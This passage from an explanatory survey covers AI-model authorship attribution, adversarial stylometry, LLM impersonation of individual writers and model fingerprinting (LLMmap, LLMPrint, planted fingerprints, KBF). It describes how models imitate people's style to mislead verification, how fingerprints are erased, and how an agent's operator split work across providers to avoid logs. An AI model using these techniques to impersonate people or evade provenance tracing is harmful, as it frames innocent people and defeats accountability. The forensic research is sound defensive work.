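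The errors also skewed towards Claude. In one run under the bottom-row conditions, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude, while recognising more than 92% of Claude's own. It was therefore less than twice as likely to label a text "Claude" when Claude wrote it as when Gemini did, a likelihood ratio below 2. Because the benchmark has equal numbers of texts from each family, at most about 57% of the texts labelled "Claude" could have been Claude's.

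Collecting more texts from the same source would not fix this. A majority vote over a hundred posts would correct most random errors, but most of the Gemini texts were attributed to Claude, so the vote would probably give the wrong family, with more apparent certainty than a single text could.

Accuracy also fell as releases got newer, and on the newest GPT version ATLAS lost its lead over one of the ordinary classifiers. The practical remedy is to retrain whenever a family gets a new version. This needn't take much text, since ATLAS scored 98.65% with 1,000 short texts per family when nothing had changed. Retraining isn't an option for retired models or for ones that a company runs privately.

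### High scores on closed lists

Much higher published figures usually come from closed-set tests. Bisztray and colleagues wrote 300 templates for programming tasks, such as sorting an array of a given size, and filled in the blanks to make 4,000 tasks. Eight models each wrote a C program for every task, producing the 32,000 programs in the LLM-AuthorBench collection.

Their classifier, CodeT5-Authorship, keeps the half of an existing code model that reads a program and replaces the half that writes one with a small network that gives a probability for each candidate. They trained it on 80% of the programs and tested it on the rest. It picked the right model 95.40% of the time among five (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku), and it told GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o 97.56% of the time. XGBoost, a standard method that works from measurements such as line counts and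 nesting depth, was right 90.8% of the time among the same five after less than a minute of training.

Comments in the code were the strongest cue. Bisztray and colleagues tested BERT, a general-purpose text classifier, and its accuracy at telling the five models apart fell from 92.65% to 85.45% when they removed the comments. Anyone can delete comments, and they did not test deliberately disguised code.

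The test was also easier than casework because the same templates, each of which produced about 13 tasks, appear in both training and testing. For example, a program that sorts 40 numbers may have been in the test while one that sorts 60 was in the training data. The researchers also tried entirely new prompts, and the classifier named the right OpenAI model with 99% and 100% confidence. That is encouraging, but a classifier's confidence doesn't measure how often it is wrong.

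Dietrich obtained similar scores on political analyses from which the model names had been removed. The measure was macro-F1, which combines the share of a candidate's texts that a method finds with the share of its attributions to that candidate that are correct, then averages over the candidates. A perfect score is 1. A small trained classifier scored 0.978 on 24 political statements that were not in its training data. Its possible labels were four commercial models and "unknown". However, the "unknown" examples came from Qwen and Llama models, and the training data included examples from both, so the score doesn't show how well the classifier would detect a source it was not trained on.

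Dietrich also asked chatbots which of the four models wrote each text. Claude was right 70.4% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did no better than guessing. Claude's accuracy rose to 99.6% when it was first given 40 labelled examples. A chatbot's opinion about who wrote a text is therefore poor evidence without such examples.

### Books by unlisted models

ATLAS cannot return "none of these" as an answer. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that can. The researchers had ten models write 325 books, averaging 49,000 words, to create GhostWriteBench. Each model drafted an outline and then wrote the book in segments, guided by the outline, the previous segment and a running summary. The researchers cut 1,500 tokens from each end of the books, where a title or marker might reveal the source. They then trained each method on books by nine of the models and tested it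 on books by the tenth, for which the correct answer was "none of these".

Their own method, TRACE, uses the small, old model GPT-2 as a measuring instrument. At each point in a book, GPT-2 gives a probability $P(v)$ to every token $v$ that could come next. Its uncertainty at that point is the entropy,

$$e = -\sum_v P(v)\log P(v),$$

which is low when one continuation is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. TRACE plots each value against the one after it. Tens of thousands of such points form a map of where the text moves between predictable and surprising passages, and the maps differ between models. A new book gets the label of the most similar map on file, unless even that one is too different. The table gives macro-F1 scores for models with at least ten training books each. The two TRACE rows differ only in how they compare maps.

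| Method | Listed model, familiar genre | Listed model, new genre | Unlisted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram counts | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| DeTeCtive (neural) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TRACE, overlap of maps | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| TRACE, slope of maps | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

No method did better than simple n-gram counts at recognising listed models in a familiar genre, but n-gram counts were the worst of the four at detecting an unlisted one. Replacing GPT-2 with Gemma, a newer small model, raised the last figure in the table from 0.37 to 0.69 but lowered the score on listed models from 0.96 to 0.87. The results also depended heavily on which model was unlisted. The overlap version of TRACE scored 0.99 when it was DeepSeek and 0.17 when it was Qwen3-Max.

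Both versions of TRACE correctly rejected all the books by ten human authors, who were also missing from the training data. A new model's prose is much closer to other models' prose than a person's is, which helps explain why detecting AI text is so much easier than identifying the model that wrote it.

TRACE also needs long texts. Its accuracy levelled off only at about 10,000 tokens, and Shetty and colleagues leave shorter texts as an open problem. MAABench shows that 200 words can be enough to pick the source from a complete list under familiar conditions, but no comparable result shows that this is enough to establish that the source isn't on the list.

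### Other languages and other kinds of writing

Most of this research uses English. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods could tell which of seven older models, or a person, wrote news articles in 18 languages. The best methods reached a macro-F1 of 0.93 when trained on all 18 languages, compared with 0.125 for guessing. When trained on English alone, the best method scored 0.43 across all the languages.

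Training on Russian alone worked better, at 0.68. The researchers suggest that Russian word endings carry so much grammar that a classifier has to learn patterns that transfer to other languages. Training on other Slavic languages gave broadly similar results, which supports that explanation but doesn't prove it. Investigators should train on samples in the language of the disputed text.

Scores fell even further when the kind of writing changed. The classifiers trained on news in all 18 languages scored at most 0.24 on social media posts. ATLAS lost less than two points when tested on patents and forum questions instead of news and reviews, but that was a much smaller change because Ko and colleagues kept the length and format of the texts nearly constant. Social media posts differ from news in length, tone and format, so the results on them don't show which difference lowered the scores.

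### Texts with more than one author

People often give a model a draft to work from, or edit what it writes. Ko and colleagues tested how mixing human and model writing affects identification, using OpenTuringBench, an older collection of news articles by seven small open models. ATLAS identified the source model for 99.80% of the ordinary articles, but for only 41.92% of the texts in which a model had revised and continued a person's writing. The best competing method identified 32.36% of these, and guessing would identify about 14%.

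A text with more than one source is hard to attribute, partly because no single label is right for it. Ko and colleagues propose that future methods identify which source contributed each part.

### Models trained on other models' outputs

Developers often train one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. This process, called distillation, can carry the teacher's style into the student. Ko and colleagues tested six public student models with declared teachers, using a version of ATLAS that could recognise only GPT, Claude and Gemini.

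For each text, they took the average log-probability $s_k$ from the variant for family $k$ and subtracted $s_0$, the figure from the unmodified open model. They then standardised the difference, much as Burrows's Delta does with word frequencies:

$$z_k = \frac{(s_k - s_0) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

The average $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ came from texts by Mistral and Llama, which belong to none of the three families. Each text was assigned to the family with the highest $z_k$. The last column below gives a separate count of the texts that no variant predicted better than the unmodified model did.

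| Model tested | Declared teacher | GPT | Claude | Gemini | No variant better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B student | GPT-5.2 | 93.6% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-8B student | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 6.1% | 63.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B student | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8% | 92.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | None | 90.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | None | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
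| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 41.5% | 27.8% | 30.6% | 0.4% |
| Falcon3-7B | None | 40.6% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 68.2% |

In all six cases, the largest share of the student's texts were attributed to the true teacher. The students in the first two rows started from the same open model but ended up resembling different teachers, so their style followed the training outputs more than the original weights.

The student in the third row is a Qwen model that anybody can download, yet ATLAS attributed 92.9% of its texts to Claude. Finding that a fraudulent email is "in Claude's style" therefore doesn't show that Claude wrote it or that it passed through Anthropic's servers. An investigator who asked Anthropic for the matching log might find none, and could wrongly conclude that the company had lost or withheld it.

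The lower rows are much weaker evidence of those models' origins. DeepSeek-V4-Pro resembles GPT about as strongly as the known GPT students do, but no public record establishes that its developer distilled GPT. Similar preference training or web data full of chatbot text could also produce the resemblance. The method could also match a model to only three families. Two comparison models with no reported distillation, Falcon3 and Granite, looked different, since no variant improved on the unmodified model for most of their texts. But two small models are a weak control group for large recent ones. It would be unfair to accuse a company of copying based on these percentages.

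### Family or version?

Researchers can distinguish models from the same developer by their text or code. C programs by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were distinguishable in 97.56% of cases. GhostWriteBench includes GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, as well as Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, and the best methods still scored 0.96 on listed models. In both studies, however, the researchers had samples from every candidate model, and these were the same kind of material as the disputed text.

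When the list of candidates doesn't include the exact version that wrote a text, it is sometimes possible to identify only the model's family. With only a few training books per model, one neural method in the GhostWriteBench tests scored 0.04 at declining to name an unlisted model. It scored 0.55 when Shetty and colleagues instead accepted a sibling as correct, such as GPT-5.1 for GPT-4.1. The boundaries between families can also be unclear. Vicuna is a Llama model with further training, and La Cava and colleagues found the two relatively hard to attribute, especially when they trained on English and tested on other languages.

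A version-level finding is therefore credible only when other evidence has narrowed the candidates to a short, complete list and the analyst can generate comparable samples from each. A company that finds a flaw in its code can meet those conditions if it knows its programmers used only two models. A family-level finding is reasonable when the tool was trained on text from the current versions and on similar writing. If the text comes from a later release and covers an unfamiliar subject, the finding is a lead to check against accounts and logs. An analyst who has only an anonymous 200-word post may be able to say that a machine probably wrote it, but should usually not name the model.

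## Disguising and imitating a writing style

The accuracy figures in the last two sections mostly come from texts whose writers weren't trying to mislead anyone. Someone who expects an investigation can hide their own style or imitate another person's. Adversarial stylometry is the study of both practices.

Imitation is a more serious problem for accountability than disguise. A careful analyst will leave a well-disguised text unattributed because no candidate fits, but a good imitation of a colleague's style creates evidence against the colleague, and each further text in that style makes the false case look stronger.

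*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes how Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie on a cruise and then sent emails in her name for almost three years to make her seem alive. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists identified the imitation because his semicolons served a different grammatical purpose from hers.

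### What untrained people can do

*Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) is an influential early study. Its main experiment had 45 participants, none of them professional writers or familiar with stylometry. Each supplied about 6,500 words of existing formal writing and then wrote two essays of about 500 words each. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style. In the other, they narrated their day in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, after reading 2,500 words of *The Road*. The task took about an hour.

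Three programs then tried to identify who wrote each essay from groups of between 5 and 40 candidates. Their accuracy on the participants' ordinary writing reached more than 95%. On the disguised essays, only one program, which measured 557 features including 403 function words, did better than guessing. When the researchers added McCarthy to the candidates, the programs attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him, although the program that did best on the disguised essays was about half as likely as the others to do so.

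These figures overstate what disguise achieves, because the study had no control group. The participants' existing samples were often on similar subjects, which made them easier to match, but the essays were on new ones, so some of the drop in accuracy came from the change of subject. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) corrected this by giving new participants the same neighbourhood essay task and randomly assigning them to write normally (21 people), hide their style (27) or imitate McCarthy (17). With ten candidates, accuracy was 40% on the normal essays and about 20% on the disguised ones, compared with 10% for guessing. The groups were small, but the comparison is much fairer.

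At 20% accuracy, the program picks the wrong person four times out of five. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine innocent candidates, it would pick each of them about 9% of the time. But Brennan and colleagues noticed that the programs often attributed disguised essays to certain participants whenever they were on the list. Disguising a writing style can therefore also shift blame to an innocent person if the analyst uses a closed-set method, though the writer can't easily choose whom.

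The 67% figure for imitation may not apply to an ordinary target. McCarthy's prose is distinctive, and the essay task called for events similar to those in the sample that participants read. An employee imitating a colleague has fewer distinctive features to copy.

Automatic disguise has improved along with translation software. Brennan and colleagues translated texts out of English and back, which hid the author poorly and often damaged the meaning. The replication used newer software, which mostly kept the meaning and reduced attribution accuracy about as much as human imitation did.

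### Models given samples of a person's writing

A language model can imitate someone's writing in seconds from a few emails. Zeng and Nini tested whether such imitations would mislead a forensic analyst. They gave GPT-4o samples of one person's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in that style. The texts were emails, chat messages and tweets, and the four kinds of instruction ranged from one sentence to a multi-stage plan. They then calculated a likelihood ratio for each imitation with each of six verification methods, including LambdaG and a version of the Impostors Method.

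The great majority of these ratios correctly favoured a different author. The elaborate instructions worked no better than the simple one. AdHominem was the weakest method, with many results close to neutral. LambdaG and the Impostors Method were slightly worse at rejecting the imitations than at rejecting ordinary texts by other people.

Two neural methods, LUAR and STAR, were better at rejecting imitations than ordinary texts by the wrong author. On emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69% higher, in relative terms, for imitations. Since no rate can exceed 100%, LUAR must have rejected fewer than 60% of the ordinary emails, so the increase partly reflects a low starting rate.

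The imitations had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the writing they copied. Zeng and Nini suggest that the neural methods may have been detecting machine writing as well as comparing authors. In casework, such a method might also reject the genuine messages of a supposed victim of imitation if that person drafts emails with a chatbot.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models that were available in January 2026. They chose the 100 most consistent writers from 2,144 Amazon reviewers and gave each model three reviews by one of them, with instructions to write a new review of a different kind of product. LUAR turned each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its style. The distance between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is

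$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 0 when they point in the same direction. Ordinary reviews by one person were 0.197 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.371 apart. An imitation succeeded if its distance from the real reviews was below 0.265, the value that best separated the two groups.

| Model | Imitations accepted as the same author | Sentences copied exactly: simple / detailed instructions |
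|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 / 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 / 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2 / 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 / 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 / 47 |

Gemini's apparent success came largely from copying. It reused hundreds of the reviewers' sentences, even when the detailed instructions told it not to copy. The reviewers themselves repeated only 58 sentences word for word between the two halves of their reviews. An investigator with the original reviews could find the copied sentences with a simple search, but one without them could be misled.

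The choice of reviewers probably made imitation easier. For five of the six models, the more consistent a person's reviews were, the closer the imitation was. A distinctive style made no reliable difference, so unusual writers may not be harder to copy.

Models aren't much better at imitating famous people, whose writing they have probably seen in training. *Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) asked three older models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Classifiers could easily tell the imitations from the originals. The most useful measurement was perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. Perplexity varied more in human writing.

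The vocabulary result differed from Zeng and Nini's. Across 3,000 of Trump's tweets, distinct words made up 9% of all words, compared with 1.1% to 2.8% for the imitations. Some of the gap arises because the imitations covered only two policy areas. But a model can also vary its words within one text while reusing the same vocabulary across thousands, so neither more nor less varied vocabulary is a general sign of machine imitation.

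Evidence also suggests that determined imitators do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite 2025 work by Alperin and colleagues in which the most successful attacks on verification systems, using open models, hid the author 92% of the time and impersonated a target 78% of the time. These were maximum rates for deliberate attacks, whereas Gupta and Ishihara tried to reproduce what a person without technical skills would do. The gap between model and human writing is also narrowing in some respects. Mikros reports that in a Japanese comparison, the output of OpenAI's o1 was closer to human writing than GPT-4o's.

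### Models trained on one person's writing

Fine-tuning a model on an author's work considerably improves its imitation of that author's style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared excerpts of up to 450 words that trained writers and three chatbots wrote in the style of well-known authors. When the chatbots had only instructions and examples, readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human imitations. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, readers with the same training judged its excerpts closer to the author's style than the human ones about 74% of the time, and general readers did so about 80% of the time.

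Fine-tuning also removed much of what marks a text as machine-written. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the earlier excerpts and only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. The median cost was $81 per author.

The readers compared two imitations with each other, so the result shows that the model beat a skilled human imitator, not that its text was indistinguishable from the author's. The study didn't report how a verification method such as LambdaG would treat the excerpts, and Zeng and Nini did not test fine-tuning. The most important forensic question, whether such methods can distinguish a fine-tuned model's imitation from the author's own writing, therefore remains open. The imitated writers had published whole books. The amount of text made little difference within the range tested, but the experiment doesn't show whether a few hundred private emails would be enough to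 imitate someone.

### Whether the model remains identifiable

Attribution to a model, rather than to a person, remained largely accurate when Ko and colleagues gave the models new roles and subjects. Models were also identifiable when they imitated real people. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers to sort their reviews into seven sources, the six models and the human reviewers, and tested them on imitations of people who were absent from the training data. The classifiers were right about 87% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Gemini's reviews were the hardest to identify, and the classifiers most often mistook them for human writing.

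This was a closed-set test, and the training texts came from the same imitation task. An analyst who suspects an imitation but has no comparable samples should expect more errors.

Mixing human and machine wording interferes with identification much more. ATLAS misidentified most of the texts in which a model had revised and continued a person's writing. That result doesn't cover texts in which a person edited a model's draft, where the effect presumably depends on how much of the draft remains.

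If a second model rewrites the whole text, an accurate classifier should name the second model, because the wording is now that model's. This could mislead anyone trying to find out which model produced the original idea, threat or false claim.

A provider can also be blamed for another model's text when no one has tried to imitate its own model. When Ko and colleagues limited ATLAS to GPT, Claude and Gemini, it attributed 93.8% of the texts by MiniMax-M2.7, a Chinese model, to Claude, and the largest share of Grok 4.7's texts to GPT.

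### Traces, length and other evidence

Disguise can leave traces of its own. Brennan and colleagues found that people hiding their style wrote shorter sentences with simpler words. In the replication, translation software sometimes left a writer's misspelling, such as "optomistic", unchanged. Such traces can clear the person being imitated, as the semicolons did in the Starbuck case, but they are much weaker evidence of who is responsible, because many honest people write short sentences or use chatbots for their correspondence. The fine-tuning results also show that a trace used by today's detectors can largely disappear.

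Another reply is that long texts are harder to disguise, which is plausible when a person does it by hand. Brennan and colleagues cite a calculation by Kacmarcik and Gamon, in which about 14 changes per 1,000 words were enough to shift the attribution of the disputed Federalist papers from Madison to Hamilton. At that rate, a 500-word letter needs seven changes and a 50,000-word book needs 700, and the writer has to avoid slipping back into old habits throughout. The argument is weaker against a model, because software doesn't get tired or forget. The experiments above don't settle whether long texts are harder to disguise, because they used texts of a few hundred words. More text also doesn't correct an error that is consistent throughout the text.

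Investigators seldom have to rely on style alone. The blogger behind "A Gay Girl in Damascus" claimed to be a Syrian woman. Investigators used other forensic evidence to show that the writer was an American, and stylometry later supported the finding.

Other evidence also determines how much a stylistic match is worth. Suppose a method recognises 95% of a suspect's texts and wrongly accepts 1% of ordinary texts by other people. If the suspect is innocent, let $q$ be the probability that the real writer was imitating them, and $s$ the probability that such an imitation succeeds. The likelihood ratio for a match is then

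$$LR = \frac{0.95}{(1-q)\times 0.01 + q\,s}.$$

With no chance of imitation, the ratio is 95. If $s$ is Gemini's success rate of 32.5%, a 5% chance of imitation lowers the ratio to about 37, and a 50% chance lowers it to less than 6. Estimating $q$, the chance of imitation, requires evidence from outside the text about who had a motive, who had access to the suspect's writing, and what their accounts and devices show.

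Those records may not exist. A person who runs an open model on their own computer creates no log at any provider. The operator of the agent that attacked the software maintainer split the agent's work among several companies so that none of them could see all of it.

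## Identifying a model by its answers to chosen questions

If the suspected model still answers requests at an endpoint, an analyst can ask it questions that different models answer differently, instead of working only from a finished text. Researchers call this active fingerprinting. A model fingerprint is a pattern of answers that distinguishes one model from others, unlike a content fingerprint, which is a stored code for a single output. Some model fingerprints arise naturally from training, and developers plant others deliberately.

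### Asking a model its name

Asking a model "what model are you?" is simple, but the answer is poor evidence. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) put such questions to 42 models. Only a few gave their own name, and those usually gave just the family, without the version or size. Others named another company or its model. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. This usually happens because developers train on text generated by other companies' models, especially OpenAI's, and some of that text names the model's maker. A provider can also put any name in the system prompt.

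*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls this identity confusion, a term that also covers related errors such as directing users to another company's documentation. Newer models still show it. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about a model's name, developer or country in stories, puzzles and pictures. If a model evaded the question, they asked up to three follow-up questions, each more direct than the last. They held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 models. MiniMax-M2.5 stated a wrong identity in 82% of its conversations and Qwen3.5-Plus in 74%, while GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did. The rate can change greatly from one release to the next, and it fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6.

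These questions were designed to elicit wrong answers, so a plain question would probably get fewer of them. Even so, a customer who gets the wrong name from an endpoint for MiniMax-M2.5 has very little evidence of a substitution. The right name is also weak evidence that the model is MiniMax-M2.5, because the system prompt may have supplied the name.

A false answer can still help identify a model if the model gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identified itself as Phi, so their answers distinguish the two. Pasquini and colleagues got the most consistent results by asking "Who created you?". System prompts affected answers to this question less than answers to questions about the model's name.

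### LLMmap's eight questions

LLMmap, a tool from Pasquini and colleagues, treats the model's name as one clue among several. It sends eight fixed questions and gives the answers to a classifier. A useful question gets different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model, whatever its system prompt and temperature. Requests for dangerous instructions often work because most models refuse them under any system prompt, but each phrases its refusal differently. Other useful questions concern the model's training data, raise an ethical issue, or mix several languages in one sentence. The team collected about 50 candidates and used a search program to find eight that worked well together, including some that were weak on their own.

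LLMmap uses an existing text-embedding model to turn each question and answer into lists of numbers, and a small neural network combines the eight question-answer pairs. In one version, the network picks a model from a fixed list. In the other, it produces a signature of 384 numbers, and LLMmap finds the closest signature in a database. The researchers trained this second network to produce similar signatures for answers from the same model and different signatures for answers from different models. Anyone can then add a new model to the database without retraining the network.

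The tests covered 42 models under many system prompts and temperatures, and some tests included retrieved documents or instructions to reason step by step. None of the test settings had appeared in training.

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pick the model from a list of 42 | 95.3% |
| Find the model's signature in the database | 91% |
| The same, for a model that the network was not trained on | 81% |
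| Decide whether a model is missing from the database | over 82% |

Pasquini and colleagues describe the second and third tasks as open-set, but the right answer was in the database both times. Only the last task tests whether LLMmap can detect when the right answer is missing.

LLMmap needs only ordinary access to a model, so it works on closed models. It is less accurate on closely related models. Llama-3-70B had the lowest closed-set accuracy, about 85%, mainly because LLMmap confused it with Smaug, a fine-tuned copy. Tracing a modified model to its parent is harder still. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap for this, the true parent ranked first in only 5 of 22 cases and in the top three in 11. Pasquini and colleagues designed LLMmap to tell versions apart, but an investigator looking into a copied model would need to identify the parent.

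### Prompts optimised against the weights

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLMPrint, which tests whether a suspect model is a fine-tuned or quantised copy of a particular base model. The investigator needs the base model's weights, so the owner of a closed model has to run the procedure or share the weights.

Each LLMPrint prompt begins "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and ends with a string of tokens that a program has adjusted for the purpose. The program picks two words and changes the string until the base model slightly prefers one of them as the start of its reply. If the model's scores for the two words are $z^+$ and $z^-$, and $z_k$ is its score for any other token $k$, the program minimises

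$$-\log \sigma(z^+ - z^-) + \alpha\,|z^+ - z^-| + \beta \max\left(0,\ \log\sum_{k} e^{z_k} - z^+\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The first term makes the model prefer the chosen word. The second keeps that preference small, because an unrelated model is unlikely to share a near-tie. The third stops all the other tokens from crowding out the two words. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance.

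The fingerprint consists of about 300 such preferences. If the suspect endpoint reports log-probabilities, the investigator can read each preference from a single reply. Otherwise they send each prompt about 100 times and count which word comes up more often, which takes 30,000 requests. The test statistic is the share of preferences that match the base model's. Unrelated models match some of them by chance, so Hu and colleagues measured the average share $\mu$ and the standard deviation $s$ among models known to be unrelated, and set the threshold at

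$$\tau = \mu + c\,s$$

for a chosen constant $c$. In an invented case, unrelated models match 55% of the preferences on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If $c$ is 3, a suspect has to match 67%, or 201 of the 300.

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five open base models and their derivatives, of which 463 were fine-tuned and 230 quantised. Using text alone, it detected between 81% and 98% of each base model's derivatives, with false positive rates of at most 1.5%. LLMmap detected 33% of the quantised copies of Llama-3-8B, with a false positive rate of 56%. The derivatives that LLMPrint missed had often changed a great deal. Among fine-tuned versions of one Mistral model, the missed ones scored almost 20% lower than the original on standard benchmarks.

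Building the fingerprint for Llama-3-8B took about 60 hours on one graphics processor, and each text-only test took about 28 minutes. A positive result shows that the suspect model descends from the base model, but not which of its many derivatives it is.

### Planted questions and answers

Developers can also plant a fingerprint before they release a model or share it with partners. They make up questions with answers that other models are unlikely to give, train the model to give those answers, and keep the pairs secret. If a suspicious endpoint later gives the planted answers, it is probably running the developer's weights or a modified copy.

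The need to identify an unknown model has arisen in practice. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) mentions miqu-1-70b, which an anonymous user posted online in 2024. It turned out to be a company's private model, leaked after the company shared it for early testing.

Chain & Hash, a design by Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem, pairs unusual questions with random words. In one example, the planted reply to a question about the thorny branches of a bougainvillea starts with "Every". Another design, EditMF, teaches the model facts about imaginary novels, such as the hero's name.

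A few matches can be very strong evidence. Suppose the owner planted 16 question-answer pairs, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving any one planted answer. If the questions are independent, the probability of three or more matches by chance is about 1 in 1.8 million. But the owner has to show that the pairs existed before the dispute. Otherwise anyone could question a rival's model, write down some odd answers and claim to have planted them. Chain & Hash makes false claims harder by using a cryptographic procedure to choose the answers.

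Planting requires the most from the owner, who has to change the weights before release and keep the pairs secret afterwards. It can't help with a model that is already public. A match identifies the weights but not who leaked them, unless the owner planted different pairs in each customer's copy.

Ordinary changes to a model can erase the planted answers by accident. In tests reported in *KinGuard* (2026), routine fine-tuning completely removed the Chain & Hash fingerprints. KinGuard's own method, which plants a body of related knowledge instead of fixed phrases, lasted better. It also worked every time when the researchers deleted 10% of the characters in the questions. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its planted fingerprints survived fine-tuning. In both papers, the researchers tested their own methods on modifications they had chosen.

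### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Someone who buys access to Claude or GPT through a reseller has neither the weights nor any secret pairs. *KBF* (Knowledge Boundary Fingerprinting; Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for that customer that uses only ordinary questions and answers. The test compares the reseller's endpoint with a reference endpoint, normally the developer's own.

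The method relies on facts that the reference model only just knows. The reference answers questions about these facts consistently, and other models often answer them differently. In tests with four reference models, the references repeated their earlier answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, and other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. Questions about well-known facts don't separate models, because most models get them right. Very obscure questions don't work either, because the reference model often changes its answer. In the same tests, the references repeated their earlier answers to very obscure questions only 39% to 45% of the time.

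The reference model's answers don't have to be correct. If it always gives the same wrong boiling point for a compound, that error is part of its fingerprint and may identify it better than a correct answer that other models also give.

**Finding the questions.** The auditor asks the reference model to propose little-known numerical facts in 15 fields, such as boiling points, drug half-lives and the release years of programming languages. Software turns each fact into a question, such as what the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane is (GPT-5.4 answers 126°C). The auditor asks the reference model each question several times, including at a higher sampling temperature, and keeps only those the model answers consistently. Each field has its own tolerance, so boiling points may differ by 3°C but release years must match exactly. The auditor can also ask a small, cheap model the same questions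 and drop any on which the two models agree.

**Measuring the reference's inconsistency.** The auditor asks the reference all the surviving questions again and counts how many answers differ from the stored ones. If 13 of 200 differ, the observed rate is 6.5%, but the true rate could be higher. KBF therefore uses a 99% upper confidence bound, here about 12%. The auditor assumes, in the reseller's favour, that an honest endpoint's answers might differ this often.

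**Testing the suspect.** The auditor sends the same questions to the reseller's endpoint and counts the disagreements. If $n$ is the number of usable answers, $k$ the number of disagreements and $p_0$ the bound, the probability of at least $k$ disagreements from an endpoint that disagrees at rate $p_0$ is

$$P(X \geq k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p_0^{\,i} (1-p_0)^{n-i}.$$

KBF raises an alarm if this probability is below 5%. With 200 questions and a bound of 12%, the auditor expects an average of at most 24 disagreements.

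| Disagreements out of 200 | Probability of at least this many at a 12% rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | about 22% | No alarm |
| 33 | about 3.6% | Lowest count that raises an alarm |
| 45 | about 0.002% | Alarm |

A count of 28 disagreements is unremarkable, but 45 is strong evidence against the endpoint. An endpoint that always used a different model would usually exceed 45, since at the agreement rates given above it would disagree on about 42 to 112 of the 200 questions.

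The method is deliberately cautious. If the reference's true rate is 6.5%, an honest endpoint will disagree on about 13 questions and hardly ever reach 33. But the formula treats the answers as independent, and KBF normally sends its questions in batches of ten. A problem with one batch may make several answers wrong together, so the very small probability the formula gives for 45 disagreements may be too low.

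### What KBF detected

Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 commercial endpoints. In 155 of the pairings, the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price band, so a reseller might have a reason to make the switch. KBF detected all 155. It raised no alarm in 16 controls, in which the endpoint served the advertised model, or in 28 further controls in September 2026 that included newer models. Zero alarms in 44 controls is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 6.6%.

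Changes in settings also affected KBF less than LLMmap. The researchers ran five models under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and retrieved documents. KBF raised no false alarms in 30 controls and detected all 60 substitutions. LLMmap, which they had adapted for this purpose, raised 19 false alarms and detected 46 substitutions. In a larger test of 80 controls, KBF raised two false alarms, both for GLM-4.7-Flash, a budget model that gave inconsistent answers to 16% of the questions.

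The basic test is less useful against partial substitution. Suppose a reseller sends 15% of requests to a cheap model that disagrees on half the questions, and the rest to the real one, which disagrees on 6.5%. The expected total is only about 26 out of 200, too few for an alarm. Fang and colleagues therefore devised a second test that compares the endpoints batch by batch. The suspect answers each batch on two occasions. Each time, it scores 1 if it disagreed with the stored answers more often than the reference did on that batch, −1 if it disagreed less often, and 0 if they tied. If $u_b$ and $v_b$ are the two scores for batch $b$, the total is

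$$T = \sum_b (u_b + v_b).$$

If the reseller is honest, the three results for each batch (one from the reference and two from the suspect) are interchangeable. The auditor can therefore shuffle their labels at random to see how large $T$ gets by chance.

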